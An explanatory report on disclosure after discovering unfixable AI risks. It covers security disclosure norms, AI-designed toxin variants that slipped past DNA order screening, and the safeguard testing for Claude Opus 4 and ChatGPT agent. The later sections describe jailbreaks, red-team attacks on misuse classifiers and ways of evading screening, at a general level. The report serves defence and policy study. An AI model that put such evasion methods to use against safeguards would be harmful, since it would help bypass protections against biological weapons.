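# What is owed after discovering a dangerous AI capability that cannot yet be fixed

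## Unfixed AI risks and the disclosure rules of computer security

A dangerous capability is something an AI system can do that could cause severe harm if someone misuses it or if the system acts wrongly on its own. Examples include breaking into computer networks and giving practical help with making a toxin. Developers usually discover such capabilities by testing a model, and outside testers and government agencies find more. Increasingly, they find them before anyone knows how to remove the danger. This leaves them with an unfixed risk, which is a danger that at least one responsible party knows about but that has no complete remedy, or has one that nobody has applied yet. They must then decide whom to tell and when, what to publish, and whether the system should go on sale or stay in use.

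Security researchers have faced similar decisions about software for about thirty years, and people who write about AI dangers have borrowed many of their terms and rules. Those rules were developed for software vulnerabilities. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) quotes the definition used by the main public catalogue of such flaws, which is roughly a weakness in software, hardware or a service that an attacker can exploit to damage its confidentiality, integrity or availability. Most vulnerabilities are mistakes in which code does something its programmer didn't intend, and correcting them takes away nothing that users wanted. A dangerous capability may involve no mistake. A model that finds security holes in a bank's code is working as its developer hoped when the bank runs it, but a thief can use the same capability.

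In that case there is no fix because the dangerous capability is inseparable from a useful skill. Making the model worse at finding holes would also make it less useful to the bank. In other cases the developer has safeguards, but people can evade them. The developer may train the model to refuse harmful requests and add a misuse classifier, a separate model that screens requests and answers and blocks the dangerous ones. Testers may still keep finding new jailbreaks, meaning inputs or techniques that make a model give help its safeguards should block. Sometimes other people have to make the repair. If a model can break into thousands of programs, the maintainers of those programs must write thousands of patches, and their users must install them. A developer that has released an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, cannot recall or update the copies.

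The developer can usually still apply a partial mitigation, which makes harm less likely or less severe without removing the capability or flaw. The residual risk is the danger that remains once every mitigation is in place.

### Four candidate duties

A person or company that knows of an unfixed risk might owe other people any of four things. The duty to warn is the simplest to justify, because people cannot guard against a danger they have not heard of. A maintainer who knows about a vulnerability can start on the patch, and a hospital that knows a product is unsafe can disconnect it.

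Whoever controls the system, or some part of its surroundings, has a duty to reduce the harm, because something can usually be done even without a fix. Security researchers have long accepted this reasoning. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) is a unit of Carnegie Mellon University that passes reports of flaws from the people who find them to the companies that can repair them. Its handbook, *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, includes a step headed "Mitigate What You Cannot Fix".

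A developer might also have a duty to hold the system back by delaying its release, withdrawing it, or giving it only to vetted users. The developer creates the exposure by releasing the model, and people without access cannot misuse it. This duty is strongest when release is irreversible, as with open weights. It also requires the greatest sacrifice of all the duties, since the withheld model might have done much good, and a rival may soon release something similar. The weight given to a rival's possible release should depend on the marginal risk, meaning the risk that one developer's action adds to the risk other developers would create anyway.

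Finally, those who discover a danger have a duty not to make it worse by what they publish. A precise description of a danger also serves, in part, as instructions for exploiting it. CERT/CC says in the guide's abstract that knowledge of vulnerabilities can help adversaries if the people running the software have no way to fix them.

Warning people conflicts with being careful about what to publish, and security researchers have long tried to reconcile the two. Their work offers much less guidance on holding back a system, because they typically find flaws in products that someone else has already sold.

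### From full disclosure to deadlines

CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices* reduces the finder's problem to two questions, repeated until nothing is left to do: what action to take, and "who else needs to know what, and when". The options range from telling nobody to full disclosure, which means publishing a flaw in detail at once, whether or not a fix exists. Under limited disclosure, a middle option, the finder tells users enough to protect themselves but, as CERT/CC describes it, withholds attack code and technical details to slow attackers while the vendor works on a fix.

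From the 1990s on, the computer security field was divided over full disclosure. Its defenders held that vendors ignored flaws nobody had heard of, and that publicity was the only way researchers could put pressure on them. Its opponents replied that attackers read the same mailing lists. As a compromise, CERT/CC (2000) announced on 3 October 2000 on Bugtraq, a mailing list on security flaws, that from 9 October it would publish vulnerabilities 45 days after they were reported to it, with or without a patch. The policy satisfied neither camp. Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, objected in Government Technology that "the bad guys don't need 45 days".

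In coordinated disclosure, the finder first tells those who can fix the flaw, and publishes after a fix or an agreed deadline. The period in which the finding stays secret is called the embargo. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still sets a default of 45 days. CERT/CC reasons that without a responsible route to publication, researchers often feel they have no choice but to go public to coerce the vendor, and often include working attack code. It thinks a shorter period would not realistically help, because 45 days is already hard for a large organisation. It will publish sooner if attackers are using a flaw, and later if the remedy needs "hard changes", such as a new technical standard or a change to the core of an operating system.

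Google Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software, including other companies' products, made the deadline famous. For over a decade before the team existed, its researchers had let vendors set the publication date. According to Google Project Zero (2019), many fixes took more than six months and some never came. The team therefore gave vendors 90 days to fix a flaw and published the details when the time ran out. It applied this rule to Apple and Microsoft, which caused some controversy. MacRumors' *Google Relaxes Project Zero Bug Disclosure Policy* (2015) reported that the team then allowed 14 extra days to vendors that had already scheduled a patch.

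The argument for deadlines is that they push vendors to fix flaws faster. A company has little reason to hurry if it believes that the only other person who knows of a flaw is a researcher who will keep quiet, but attackers may already have found it. By July 2025, Google Project Zero counted 95 flaws published without a patch and 2,131 still inside their deadline or fixed, and put the share fixed in time at 95.5%. One vendor's response time on the same product improved by 40% over seven years. These numbers come from the team that set the deadlines, and they include no comparison with vendors who faced none. The team also concedes that some vendors put its reports ahead of others that had no deadline, so part of the gain may come from vendors reordering their work. Still, these limitations probably don't account for all of the contrast with the decade before.

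Disclosing those 95 unpatched flaws could have put the software's users at risk, but Project Zero maintained that publication gave attackers little help in the short run. Its reports usually described one flaw, while a real attack needs a chain of them, and anyone able to build the rest of the chain could probably have found a flaw of their own.

AI has weakened that reply, because it supplies some of the skill. It has also shortened disclosure deadlines. On 13 November 2026, Silvanovich (2026) announced in *Policy and Disclosure* that Project Zero would now publish 90 days after a report whether or not the vendor had fixed the flaw, and would drop the extra 30 days it used to allow for users to install a patch. The period falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. She wrote that language models make it more likely that several parties will find the same bug, and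 that they let attackers work backwards from a patch to the flaw almost at once. Project Zero is moving in stages because vendors warned that an abrupt change would expose unfixed flaws to attackers, and that companies facing an impossible deadline might stop trying to meet it.

Three days later the AI developer Anthropic, whose models find vulnerabilities in other people's software, also shortened its disclosure window. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the window from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, for reports made from 1 January 2027. The old window was based on the assumption that a second discovery of the same bug was unlikely, but Anthropic reports that rediscoveries are becoming more common. Some of those who have to repair the flaws dislike the move to shorter deadlines. In *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*,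 written for Red Hat, a company that maintains open-source software, Fox (2026) argued in October that the speed of AI "cannot trump" the need for a process built on people and trust.

### Spectre and Meltdown

Faster deadlines help only if the vendor can meet them. The best-known case where no vendor could is Spectre and Meltdown, two sets of processor flaws that became public in January 2018.

A modern processor saves time by predicting which instructions a program will need next and running them early. When the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but the discarded work leaves traces in its fast memory. An attacker who measures how quickly memory responds can reconstruct secrets, such as passwords, from those traces. Chipmakers could not switch prediction off without badly slowing everyone's machines, and they could not change the circuits in chips they had already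 sold. Makers of chips, browsers and operating systems shipped workarounds that blocked the known attacks but slowed machines somewhat and left the underlying design in place.

Google Project Zero waited 216 days before publishing Spectre and Meltdown, the longest of the ten extensions it had granted among 2,103 cases. The extra months allowed time for partial mitigations but could not produce a complete fix, so the remaining risk became public along with the mitigations when the embargo ended. Far more people also had to be told in advance than Project Zero normally allows, because the flaws affected most of the world's processors and a great many companies needed to know. By default, Project Zero does not share its reports with third parties that merely use an affected product, because it has seen wider sharing lead to leaks, slower patches and arbitrary choices about whom to include.

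Security researchers responded by allowing exceptions. Silvanovich still allows one for cases like Spectre and Meltdown under the stricter 2026 rules, and Anthropic will negotiate a separate timetable for flaws in critical infrastructure or technical specifications. The conditions that made Spectre and Meltdown exceptional are common in AI. A dangerous capability that can't be separated from useful skill is much more like a processor's guessing ahead than a programmer's mistake.

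### Which assumptions fail for AI

Coordinated disclosure works best when the finder can report the flaw to one vendor, the vendor can patch it, and anyone can then test whether it is gone.

Assuming a single vendor was already something of a simplification. CERT/CC regularly coordinates the handling of flaws that many companies share. Its notice *Multiple vendors vulnerable to Unicode Normalization Collision on macOS (APFS)* (2026), for example, concerns file-handling errors in a range of applications. But those companies were at least all repairing versions of the same fault. When a model is good at breaking into software in general, its developer controls access to the model, while hundreds of unrelated maintainers control the fixes for the holes it finds. When a jailbreak works against several developers' models, each developer has to fix its own safeguards.

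Disclosure deadlines are less effective for AI because the developer is often also the finder. A deadline puts pressure on a software vendor because an outsider knows about the flaw and will publish it on a set date. If a company discovers a dangerous capability in its own unreleased model, no outsider knows about it, and the company sets its own deadline unless a law requires it to report.

Patches are also scarcer for AI models. Cattell and colleagues list three remedies for a flaw in a machine-learning model: retraining it, changing its architecture or redefining its purpose. Each is slow or changes what the product is. Some disclosure policies allow earlier publication when a vendor will not fix a flaw. As of 2025, Project Zero opened its report to the public once a vendor said it would not issue a patch. The security firm VulnCheck normally allows 120 days, but under its *Vulnerability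 Disclosure Policy* that timetable may lapse if the vendor does not intend to fix the flaw. This makes sense as a penalty for a vendor that is unwilling to make the effort. Applied to a jailbreak that nobody knows how to stop, it would speed up publication in the cases where publication helps defenders least.

A software patch succeeds if it stops an attack that worked before. Cattell and colleagues point out that machine-learning models have no such distinct exploited and unexploited states. Everyone expects a spam filter to miss some messages, so its developer learns very little from a report of one missed message, but a lot from a simple method that reliably gets past the filter. A developer that blocks a particular jailbreak likewise learns little about the next one. And since most people use these models over the internet, without seeing which version they are using, an outsider often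 cannot rerun the old attack to check the repair. Cattell and colleagues propose a parallel system for AI flaws, with an independent panel to settle disputes. Even in ordinary software, the test had become harder to apply. Project Zero negotiated with vendors so often over whether a bug counted as fixed that its 2026 policy no longer makes publication depend on the answer.

### When a warning helps

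Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked whether publishing AI research reduces misuse, and warned against borrowing the answer from computer security. People in AI were already borrowing from that field. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a text-generating model, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce fake news. It described the staged release that followed as an experiment in "responsible disclosure". Critics of the decision also drew on computer security. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt the model and published their version to show that an attacker could rebuild it too, and one of them pointed out that security researchers often delay publication by only about a month.

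Shevlane and Dafoe argue that the effect of publishing depends on how much it helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. They ask whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway, and whether attackers could use it. They also ask whether defenders already know, how many more people would start work on a solution, whether an effective solution exists, and how hard it would be to spread. Nearly all of these factors favor disclosing software vulnerabilities. Attackers often find them independently, a patch may take only weeks, it removes the flaw entirely, and automatic updates deliver it to users.

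Disclosure does less to help defenders in some other fields. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from any one of its ordinary keys. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys, which would have meant changing locks one by one all over the world. A design for a uranium centrifuge is a more extreme case, since it helps a state build a bomb but doesn't help its neighbours protect themselves.

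Shevlane and Dafoe concluded, tentatively, that publication would do net harm to security in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than it does in computer security. Their main reason was that AI misuse tends to exploit social habits, which nobody can patch. For example, criminals had recently imitated a chief executive's voice on the telephone, and people cannot easily stop recognising each other by voice. This reason carries less weight for a model that breaks into software, so the conclusion applies to such a model less well than the list of questions does. Patches can fix the kind of holes the model finds, and the difficulty is how many holes there are and how many people must repair them.

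They also rule out the common excuse that another group will soon publish the same thing. Researchers should instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This directly challenges arguments based on marginal risk, since every developer in a race can truthfully say that the others would have gone ahead.

An invented example shows how their questions interact. Suppose an AI developer learns of a serious flaw in equipment that many companies use, and repair will take 24 months if only a few trusted engineers work on it quietly. Each month there is a 3% chance that someone else finds the flaw. The developer could instead issue a bare warning, saying that the flaw exists and roughly where, but giving no details. The warning would prompt more people to look, raising the monthly chance to 5%, but would also bring more engineers and money to the repair. If the monthly chance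 is *p* and repair takes *T* months, the chance that someone else finds the flaw before the repair is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*T*.

| Choice (illustrative figures) | Monthly chance of discovery | Months to repair | Chance of discovery before repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 3% | 24 | 52% |
| Bare warning, repair much faster | 5% | 10 | 40% |
| Bare warning, repair slightly faster | 5% | 20 | 64% |

The warning is worth giving if it cuts the repair time to ten months, but not if it cuts it only to twenty. The break-even point is a little over fourteen months. To justify either warning or staying silent, a developer must therefore estimate how much a warning would speed up the repair, which depends on people outside the company.

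Computer security has a counterpart to the bare warning. In July 2025, Project Zero announced a trial in which it would name the vendor and product within about a week of reporting a flaw, along with the date the disclosure deadline expires (Willis, 2025). The team had earlier argued that such notices give attackers almost nothing, because all complex software contains flaws. That argument holds for a media player but is less convincing for something experts believed sound, because an attacker who hears that it has a weakness learns that a search is worthwhile.

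The starting figure of 3% matters as well, and it is the one that AI is pushing up. Suppose the chance of discovery is already 10% a month under silence and 12% after a warning. Silence for 24 months now gives a 92% chance of discovery, and so does a warning that cuts repair only to 20 months. The slow repair that made warning a mistake in the table now makes it a tie, since the secret was unlikely to last in any case. This is the reasoning behind the shorter deadlines of November 2026, in miniature. (The sums are crude. They hold the monthly chance constant, and they count every discovery as equally bad, although the next person to find the flaw may be another defender.)

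All of this assumes that a repair will eventually arrive. If none is possible, the chance of discovery approaches certainty over time whatever the developer does, and a warning makes discovery come sooner, after an average of 20 months instead of 33 on the first set of figures. But people who hear the warning may reduce the damage by no longer using the equipment, moving their data elsewhere or watching more closely for intruders. Over two years, the chance of discovery is 52% under silence and 71% after a warning, so the warning does more good than harm only if it cuts the damage from a discovery by more than about 27%. A confidential warning to those best able to protect themselves can do better than a public one, because it may achieve most of that reduction while barely raising the chance of discovery.

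An embargo also has no natural end if a patch will never come, because a deadline cannot speed one up. In an appendix on accidental harms, Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that researchers with a defective system could delay publication until they have solved the problem. A developer that sees no prospect of solving it would have to hold the system back indefinitely or release it and accept the residual risk. A developer that has already published the weights can no longer hold the system back.

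## AI-designed toxins that passed DNA order screening

Biologists already face a version of this problem, because much of the software that designs new proteins is free to download and nobody can withdraw it. In autumn 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, was preparing a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. He asked his colleague Bruce Wittmann whether such software could rewrite a known toxin so that the companies that make DNA to order would fail to recognise it. Wittmann found that it could. They could do nothing about the design software, so they spent ten months confidentially helping the DNA companies improve their checks, and deciding what to publish took even longer.

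### Screening by resemblance

A protein is a chain of amino acids whose order largely determines the shape it folds into and therefore what it does. A laboratory testing a new protein usually orders the DNA that encodes it from a synthesis company. The larger companies have long checked both the customer and the sequence before shipping. In a 2025 Microsoft Research podcast, Tessa Alexanian of the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a Geneva-based nonprofit, explained that this is a good place for a safeguard because a biological design cannot hurt anyone until somebody physically makes it, whereas computer security has no equally clear checkpoint.

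Most screening software, as *Beyond sequence similarity* describes it, searches a large database for the closest match to an order. It flags the order if that match is a known sequence of concern, and otherwise the company can clear it. This catches natural toxins and their near relatives. AI design tools weaken the method because they can propose a protein with an unfamiliar sequence but much the same predicted shape as a natural toxin. Horvitz and Wittmann likened this to paraphrasing a sentence, and called their work the Paraphrase Project.

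Suppliers had already adapted to a milder form of this problem. Biologists had begun changing the DNA of ordinary genes so that other organisms could read them more efficiently. This left the protein unchanged but made the DNA look unfamiliar, so companies that had compared only DNA started comparing the encoded proteins too. AI-designed toxins made the protein sequence an unreliable guide as well.

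### Ten months of confidential work

Wittmann first generated thousands of rewritten versions of the toxin ricin. Two large suppliers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies (IDT), ran the sequences through their screening software without making any DNA, and the software missed them. (*Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025), an article in MIT's student newspaper, The Tech, says that four companies were involved at this stage and that virtually all of the potentially harmful sequences passed.) Wittmann and Horvitz reported the result in an internal Microsoft report dated 27 October 2023.

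The suppliers' chief executives and chief scientists were among the first to know, because Horvitz needed their help to run the test. He then showed the report to a few trusted contacts, some of them in government. Horvitz told The Tech that Greg McKelvey, then the biosecurity lead of the US National Security Council, read the report at the workshop and told him, "You probably don't want to distribute this." A biosecurity lead at the White House science office called it the first "zero day" in AI and biosecurity. In computer security, a zero day is a flaw that defenders do not know about and so have had no time to prepare for.

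Horvitz acted on the comparison by consulting Microsoft's security executives and setting up a response group modelled on a computer emergency response team. Its members came from IBBIS, the University of Birmingham, the two suppliers and three organisations that work on screening software (RTX BBN Technologies, Battelle and Aclid). According to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, Jacob Beal of RTX BBN asked the group early on whom they could safely tell. They settled on a rough rule that they could bring in anyone with the tools and skill to repeat the experiment within a few hours, since secrecy could not keep the finding from such a person anyway.

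Wittmann recalled that the major screening platforms had a patch within a week or two. But the group knew only that the software could now recognise rewritten ricin, and a fix tuned to one example may fail on others. So they widened the test to 72 proteins. Of these, 62 were toxins, most already subject to export controls or similar rules, and ten came from viruses. Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards* reports roughly 76,000 rewritten versions. Four screening tools checked them before and after further patching.

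*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, Science, 2025) reports that before the patches, the tools flagged nearly all of the 72 proteins in their original form but let many of the rewritten versions through. Performance varied widely, and the worst tool missed more than 75% of the rewritten versions, according to the news story *Made-to-order bioweapons?*. After the patches, the four tools still missed an average of about 3% of the versions that seemed most likely to work.

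That 3% is hard to convert into a probability of harm. Design software produces variants easily, and an attacker would need only one that worked. But the attacker would not know which variants fell into the 3%, and suppliers check customers as well as sequences. James Diggans, who runs biosecurity at Twist, said in Michigan Public's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* (2025) that his company had referred fewer than five orders to law enforcement in ten years. This suggests few people try, although the figure excludes any orders the screening software missed.

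Nobody knows whether any of the variants would have been toxic, because the team made none of the proteins and judged them only by computer predictions of their shape. Natalio Krasnogor, a synthetic biologist at Newcastle University, pointed out in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on strengthening biosecurity screening* that the team had not considered whether the designs could be built. He added that turning a sequence into a useful quantity of a working toxin takes expertise, equipment, time and money. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist at Johns Hopkins University, told Michigan Public that laboratory tests would be an important check but that treaties against biological weapons might forbid them.

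The study therefore showed that screening had a weakness, but not how dangerous that weakness was. Acting before that was known still seems right, because finding out would have required making suspected toxins, while the first patch took two weeks and caused ordinary customers little trouble. Deciding whether to withdraw a valuable product on evidence this incomplete would be much harder for a developer.

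Around July 2024 the group told the rest of the industry through the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an association of more than 40 companies and organisations in ten countries that compete for business but cooperate on screening. Diggans chairs its board. Members learned about the flaw, the patch and where to get the updated software at the same time. In Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, Horvitz writes that the patches "have now been adopted globally". He does not say how many suppliers installed them, and a patch has no effect on orders placed with a supplier that does not screen. In 2024 the US government drew up a framework that would steer federal research money to suppliers that screen, but it was rewriting that framework when the study came out.

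The confidential period was longer than the 216 days that Google Project Zero allowed for Spectre and Meltdown. No outsider set a deadline, and the speed of the first patches suggests that the suppliers did not need one to get started. It is harder to say whether a deadline would have shortened the months of wider testing.

### Who may see the data

In coordinated disclosure, researchers usually publish the details once a patch is in place. The team instead spent a year and a half to nearly two years, by Wittmann's estimate, working out what to publish, because the patches had reduced the danger but not eliminated it. A full account of how the tools failed could help someone search for the remaining gaps.

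The officials and biosecurity specialists the team consulted disagreed. Some said that nobody can build defences against a threat that researchers will not describe. Others thought an engineered pathogen could do such severe harm that the information should never be shared. A version of the paper posted in December 2024, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, withheld a good deal of information. According to *The Tech*, *Science* rejected the first submission because its description was too vague for anyone to reproduce the work. Horvitz was not surprised, since the team wanted to prevent the wrong people from reproducing it.

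The authors published the paper on 2 October 2025 and gave the sensitive material to IBBIS, which decides who may have it. They chose what to restrict by asking how much each item would add to what a malicious person could already do with free software. They sorted the restricted material into three tiers. The first was the rewritten sequences alone, which might save such a person some effort. The second added a record of which sequences the tools had flagged, which would save more. The third was the finished code for the whole procedure.

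Applicants tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they want the material for. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes non-disclosure terms. Alexanian said the process was designed to look for reasons to exclude people, so most researchers with a recognisable institution and a plausible purpose should get access. Anyone refused is told why and can reply.

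The restricted tiers also made it possible to share more. Alexanian noted that the Science paper contains much that the 2024 version left out. Even in that earlier version, the data had helped persuade readers. In January 2025, signatories of a set of commitments on responsible biological design told her that they found its argument more convincing than those of other papers on AI and biosecurity, which often contained little data. Developers of new screening software can also get the actual sequences to test against, which a redacted paper would not have given them.

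The most obvious objection to restricting the data is that a skilled attacker does not need the files. The team built its procedure from open-source tools, and the group based its rule about whom to tell on the assumption that some people could repeat the experiment in hours. Restricting the data therefore slows down only less skilled attackers. That may still be worthwhile if most attackers are less skilled, but nobody has measured how many there are, or how much the restrictions hinder honest researchers. The restrictions probably most hinder people without a well-known employer, who must explain why they lack one.

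IBBIS decides who can see the data, but it has ties to the study. Its technical lead, Alexanian, is one of the study's authors, and Microsoft, the lead author's employer, gave it an endowment to run the programme. A scientist who doubts the results must therefore apply for the data to an organisation that helped produce them, and must write back to the same organisation to contest a refusal. There is no sign that IBBIS has treated anyone unfairly, and few other bodies had both the expertise and the willingness to do the job. But an appeal to someone outside the project would have been fairly easy to add.

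The restrictions also have no end date. Microsoft modelled the endowment on a Stanford study of AI that is meant to last as long as the university, and arranged for another trusted organisation to take over if IBBIS closes. The terms allow the material to be declassified "when risks subside", but set no test or date for deciding that they have. Unlike an embargo on a software flaw, which expires unless somebody extends it, these restrictions remain until somebody lifts them, and the people who can lift them have little to gain by doing so.

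### A warning without a repair

In an earlier case, Urbina and colleagues (2022) had no patch to offer when they went public. They had asked an AI drug-discovery model for molecules with the properties of nerve agents. Michigan Public recounts that it produced 40,000 candidates in under six hours. They included the known chemical weapon VX and many unfamiliar molecules that the model predicted would be more toxic. The team made none of the molecules and withheld their structures, but reported that generating them had been easy.

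In both cases the researchers relied on predictions and withheld the most dangerous details. The cases differed in whether anyone was in a position to fix the problem. Horvitz's group could privately alert the small number of companies whose software screens DNA orders, and keeping the finding quiet gave those companies time to repair the software. Urbina's group had found a general ability in a kind of model that drug companies have good reasons to want. No vendor could remove that ability with an update, and nobody was working on a repair, so keeping quiet would not have led to one.

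That makes their publication easier to defend than it may first seem. A warning alone could lead other laboratories to restrict access to their models and prompt governments to think about the problem. Malicious readers also learned from it that the approach was promising, and that could not be undone. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University, summarised their message as a warning and nothing more. He praised the later DNA study for finding a way to respond, but said it too "leaves us dangling" about how to get ahead of the technology.

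### Tests since the patch

*The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, July 2026), a follow-up by the Microsoft team, tested whether the patched software could still recognise rewritten proteins when an order contained only short pieces of the gene. Two of the four tools did so reliably with no further changes. Of the other two, one missed too many pieces and one raised too many false alarms, though newer versions of both did better.

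The result is reassuring within limits. The team used 5,505 sequences from the original project and, apart from the unaltered originals, chose only those that at least three of the four tools had already caught when intact. The test therefore shows that breaking up a recognisable sequence does not easily hide it, but it provides little evidence about the sequences that had originally escaped detection. It also does not cover newer design software. Diggans had asked for tests of newer software when the Science paper appeared, because the design tools in the study were already two years old. He wanted the exercise repeated every six months. *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening*, a later review, also argues that screening needs to be tested by people acting as attackers.

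A laboratory study that Wittmann and colleagues cite provides better evidence about the residual risk. Researchers made rewritten versions of harmless proteins and checked whether they still worked. They found signs that the design tools they tested may not be good enough to produce a protein that keeps its function and also differs enough to get past updated screening. Harmless proteins are an imperfect stand-in for toxins, but this is the closest anyone has come to the experiment that Casadevall thought treaties might rule out. The results suggest that the patches reduced the practical danger more than the 3% figure implies.

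The team does not expect this to last. If design software learns to make working proteins that barely resemble natural ones, current screening tools will become ineffective, however well their makers maintain them. Screening would then have to predict what a protein does. Researchers have begun to build software for this, but as of July 2026 none of it was ready for use on real orders. The team is unsure whether such predictions are possible for very short pieces of DNA. They again left the study's sensitive data with IBBIS.

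This has revived the question of whether to control the design tools themselves. Wittmann prefers safeguards in the surrounding system, such as screening and customer checks, because the same design ability serves medicine and misuse, and people cannot tell a maker's purpose from a protein sequence as they might from a violent image. In January 2026 Carter proposed, in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, that developers also vet the users of some tools. Vetting comes too late for the software that Wittmann used, which anyone can already copy. It could still work for a new tool that can defeat resemblance-based screening, if its developer recognised this before release and told the DNA suppliers. Alexanian wants IBBIS to set up a channel for such reports, so that suppliers can start working on a fix before the developer publishes.

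## Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent: release under partial safeguards

A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can refuse requests, watch for misuse and switch the model off, which the makers of downloadable protein-design tools cannot do. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI relied on this kind of control to release models that worried them. Anthropic's was Claude Opus 4, a general-purpose language model released in May. OpenAI's was ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot released in July that can browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks for a user. Neither company had shown that its model could help a novice make a biological weapon, but because they could not rule it out, both added safeguards meant for a model that could.

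### The tests that worried Anthropic

Anthropic's safety framework is a published policy that ties levels of dangerous capability to required safeguards. In 2025 it included a promise not to train or release a dangerous model without adequate protections. One of its thresholds was the ability to significantly help people with basic scientific training make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model past that threshold needed the protections Anthropic calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3).

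The most direct test was an uplift trial, which measures how much better people do with the model than without it. Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten outside participants up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only ordinary internet resources, while others could also use a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Graders from Deloitte gave the internet group an average score of 25% and the Claude Opus 4 group 63%, each ±13 points. Every participant made at least one critical mistake.

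The model had therefore improved scores 2.53-fold. Anthropic judged that risk would remain acceptable up to a 2.8-fold improvement and that a fivefold improvement would create significant additional risk. The result was below the 2.8-fold threshold, but a score of 70%, which was within the margin of error, would have reached it.

Other tests gave mixed results. On one of two long tasks about acquiring a virus, the model's best of five attempts scored 0.83, above the 0.80 that Anthropic treats as positive evidence of the capability. Deloitte's biosecurity specialists thought the model substantially increased risk in parts of the process but made errors that would still have stopped many attackers. The model beat experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, far short of the 27 that would have caused alarm and one fewer than its predecessor. Anthropic also tested whether its models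 could get a virus's DNA past the order screening that Wittmann and colleagues had studied. The models could design fragments that would either assemble correctly or evade screening, but never fragments that did both.

Anthropic shared its full assessment with its outside testers but kept some thresholds and results from the public. It also didn't explain how it chose the limits for the uplift trial. Ho and Berg (2025), of the research group Epoch AI, pointed out that five times a baseline of 25% is 125%, which is impossible if scores stop at 100%. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, they compared the biological tests of eight developers and found no strong evidence that language models enable amateurs to make biological weapons, partly because the tests barely cover laboratory skill or access to equipment. But the tests didn't rule this out either, and Ho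 and Berg concluded that Anthropic was "largely justified" in its caution.

Anthropic's rule was written for this kind of result. When it announced the safeguards, Anthropic explained that a model gets the stronger protections if it reaches the threshold or if the company has not yet determined that the model is sufficiently far below it. Without the second condition, a developer could keep selling a model without the stronger protections while its tests remained inconclusive, and would have little reason to run better ones. Anthropic had begun preparing the protections after its previous model showed some improvement on the same tests. It called the decision precautionary and reserved the right to remove the protections if further testing showed that Claude Opus 4 didn't need them.

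### OpenAI's case for caution

Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the High capability threshold if it can meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the company had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent met this threshold. The model was little better than o3, OpenAI's earlier reasoning model, on several tests. It did no better than o3 at troubleshooting virology experiments, and it remained below the median expert at correcting faulty laboratory protocols.

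ChatGPT agent's advantage was in finding and combining obscure sources. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, gave it ten very hard questions that required searching the scientific literature. It answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. SecureBio also found it more accurate than earlier models at identifying ways to do the most harm with the least effort. Seven outside experts each spent three to five hours with a version that had no safeguards. They thought it might reduce days of research to minutes, although it also made errors that could set back a semi-experienced person by months.

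OpenAI treated the model as High because small gains add up. Its previous models were already close to the threshold, and each improvement looked minor by itself, so a developer waiting for one dramatic jump might cross the threshold without noticing. This is a good argument, but OpenAI was making a judgement about one release, on the recommendation of an internal safety group. Anthropic's written rule left less room to decide differently next time.

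### The layers of protection

Both companies start by training the model to refuse. OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent to reject any request for help with weapons and to answer only in general terms about biology that could be used for either medicine or an attack. It then tested the model on prompts from red teamers, people with doctorates relevant to biosafety whom it had recruited to attack the safeguards. With this training alone, the model responded safely to 87.9% of the hardest prompts and to 96.9% of a set of risky prompts that resembled ordinary traffic. The red teamers also flagged 25 conversations in which the system had been too cautious about harmless biology.

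Refusal training is the easiest layer to defeat. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) notes that anyone could find universal jailbreaks, techniques that work across many harmful requests, for most models of the time. Anthropic therefore relies mainly on misuse classifiers, which are separate language models that run during the conversation. To build them, it listed prohibited, borderline and acceptable uses, generated artificial examples of each, and trained the classifiers to tell them apart. At launch, the classifiers covered only biological weapons.

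Anthropic tested an earlier version of its classifiers in a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, four did so on all eight, after an average of about 50 hours' work. This result is less reassuring about the classifiers Anthropic put into service, because the ones in the challenge were larger and blocked more harmless requests. The version intended for release blocked 99.7% of about 10,000 prompts that disguised harmful biology questions using known jailbreaks, but attackers also invent new ones. Paid testers found a small number of jailbreaks that might have worked against the newer classifiers, and Anthropic says it has remedies for all of them.

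A jailbreak can also make the model's answers worse. Anthropic gave 24 people with scientific training but no biology experience up to 16 hours to plan how to obtain an infectious virus. Eight had only the internet, eight had a model without safeguards, and eight had a model with safeguards plus a tool that applied an expert-developed jailbreak. The group using the model without safeguards did significantly better than the other two. The jailbreak group did no better than the internet-only group, even though it got an extra day because of technical problems. This is good evidence about that jailbreak, but with eight people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit, and Anthropic cautions that other jailbreaks may degrade the answers less.

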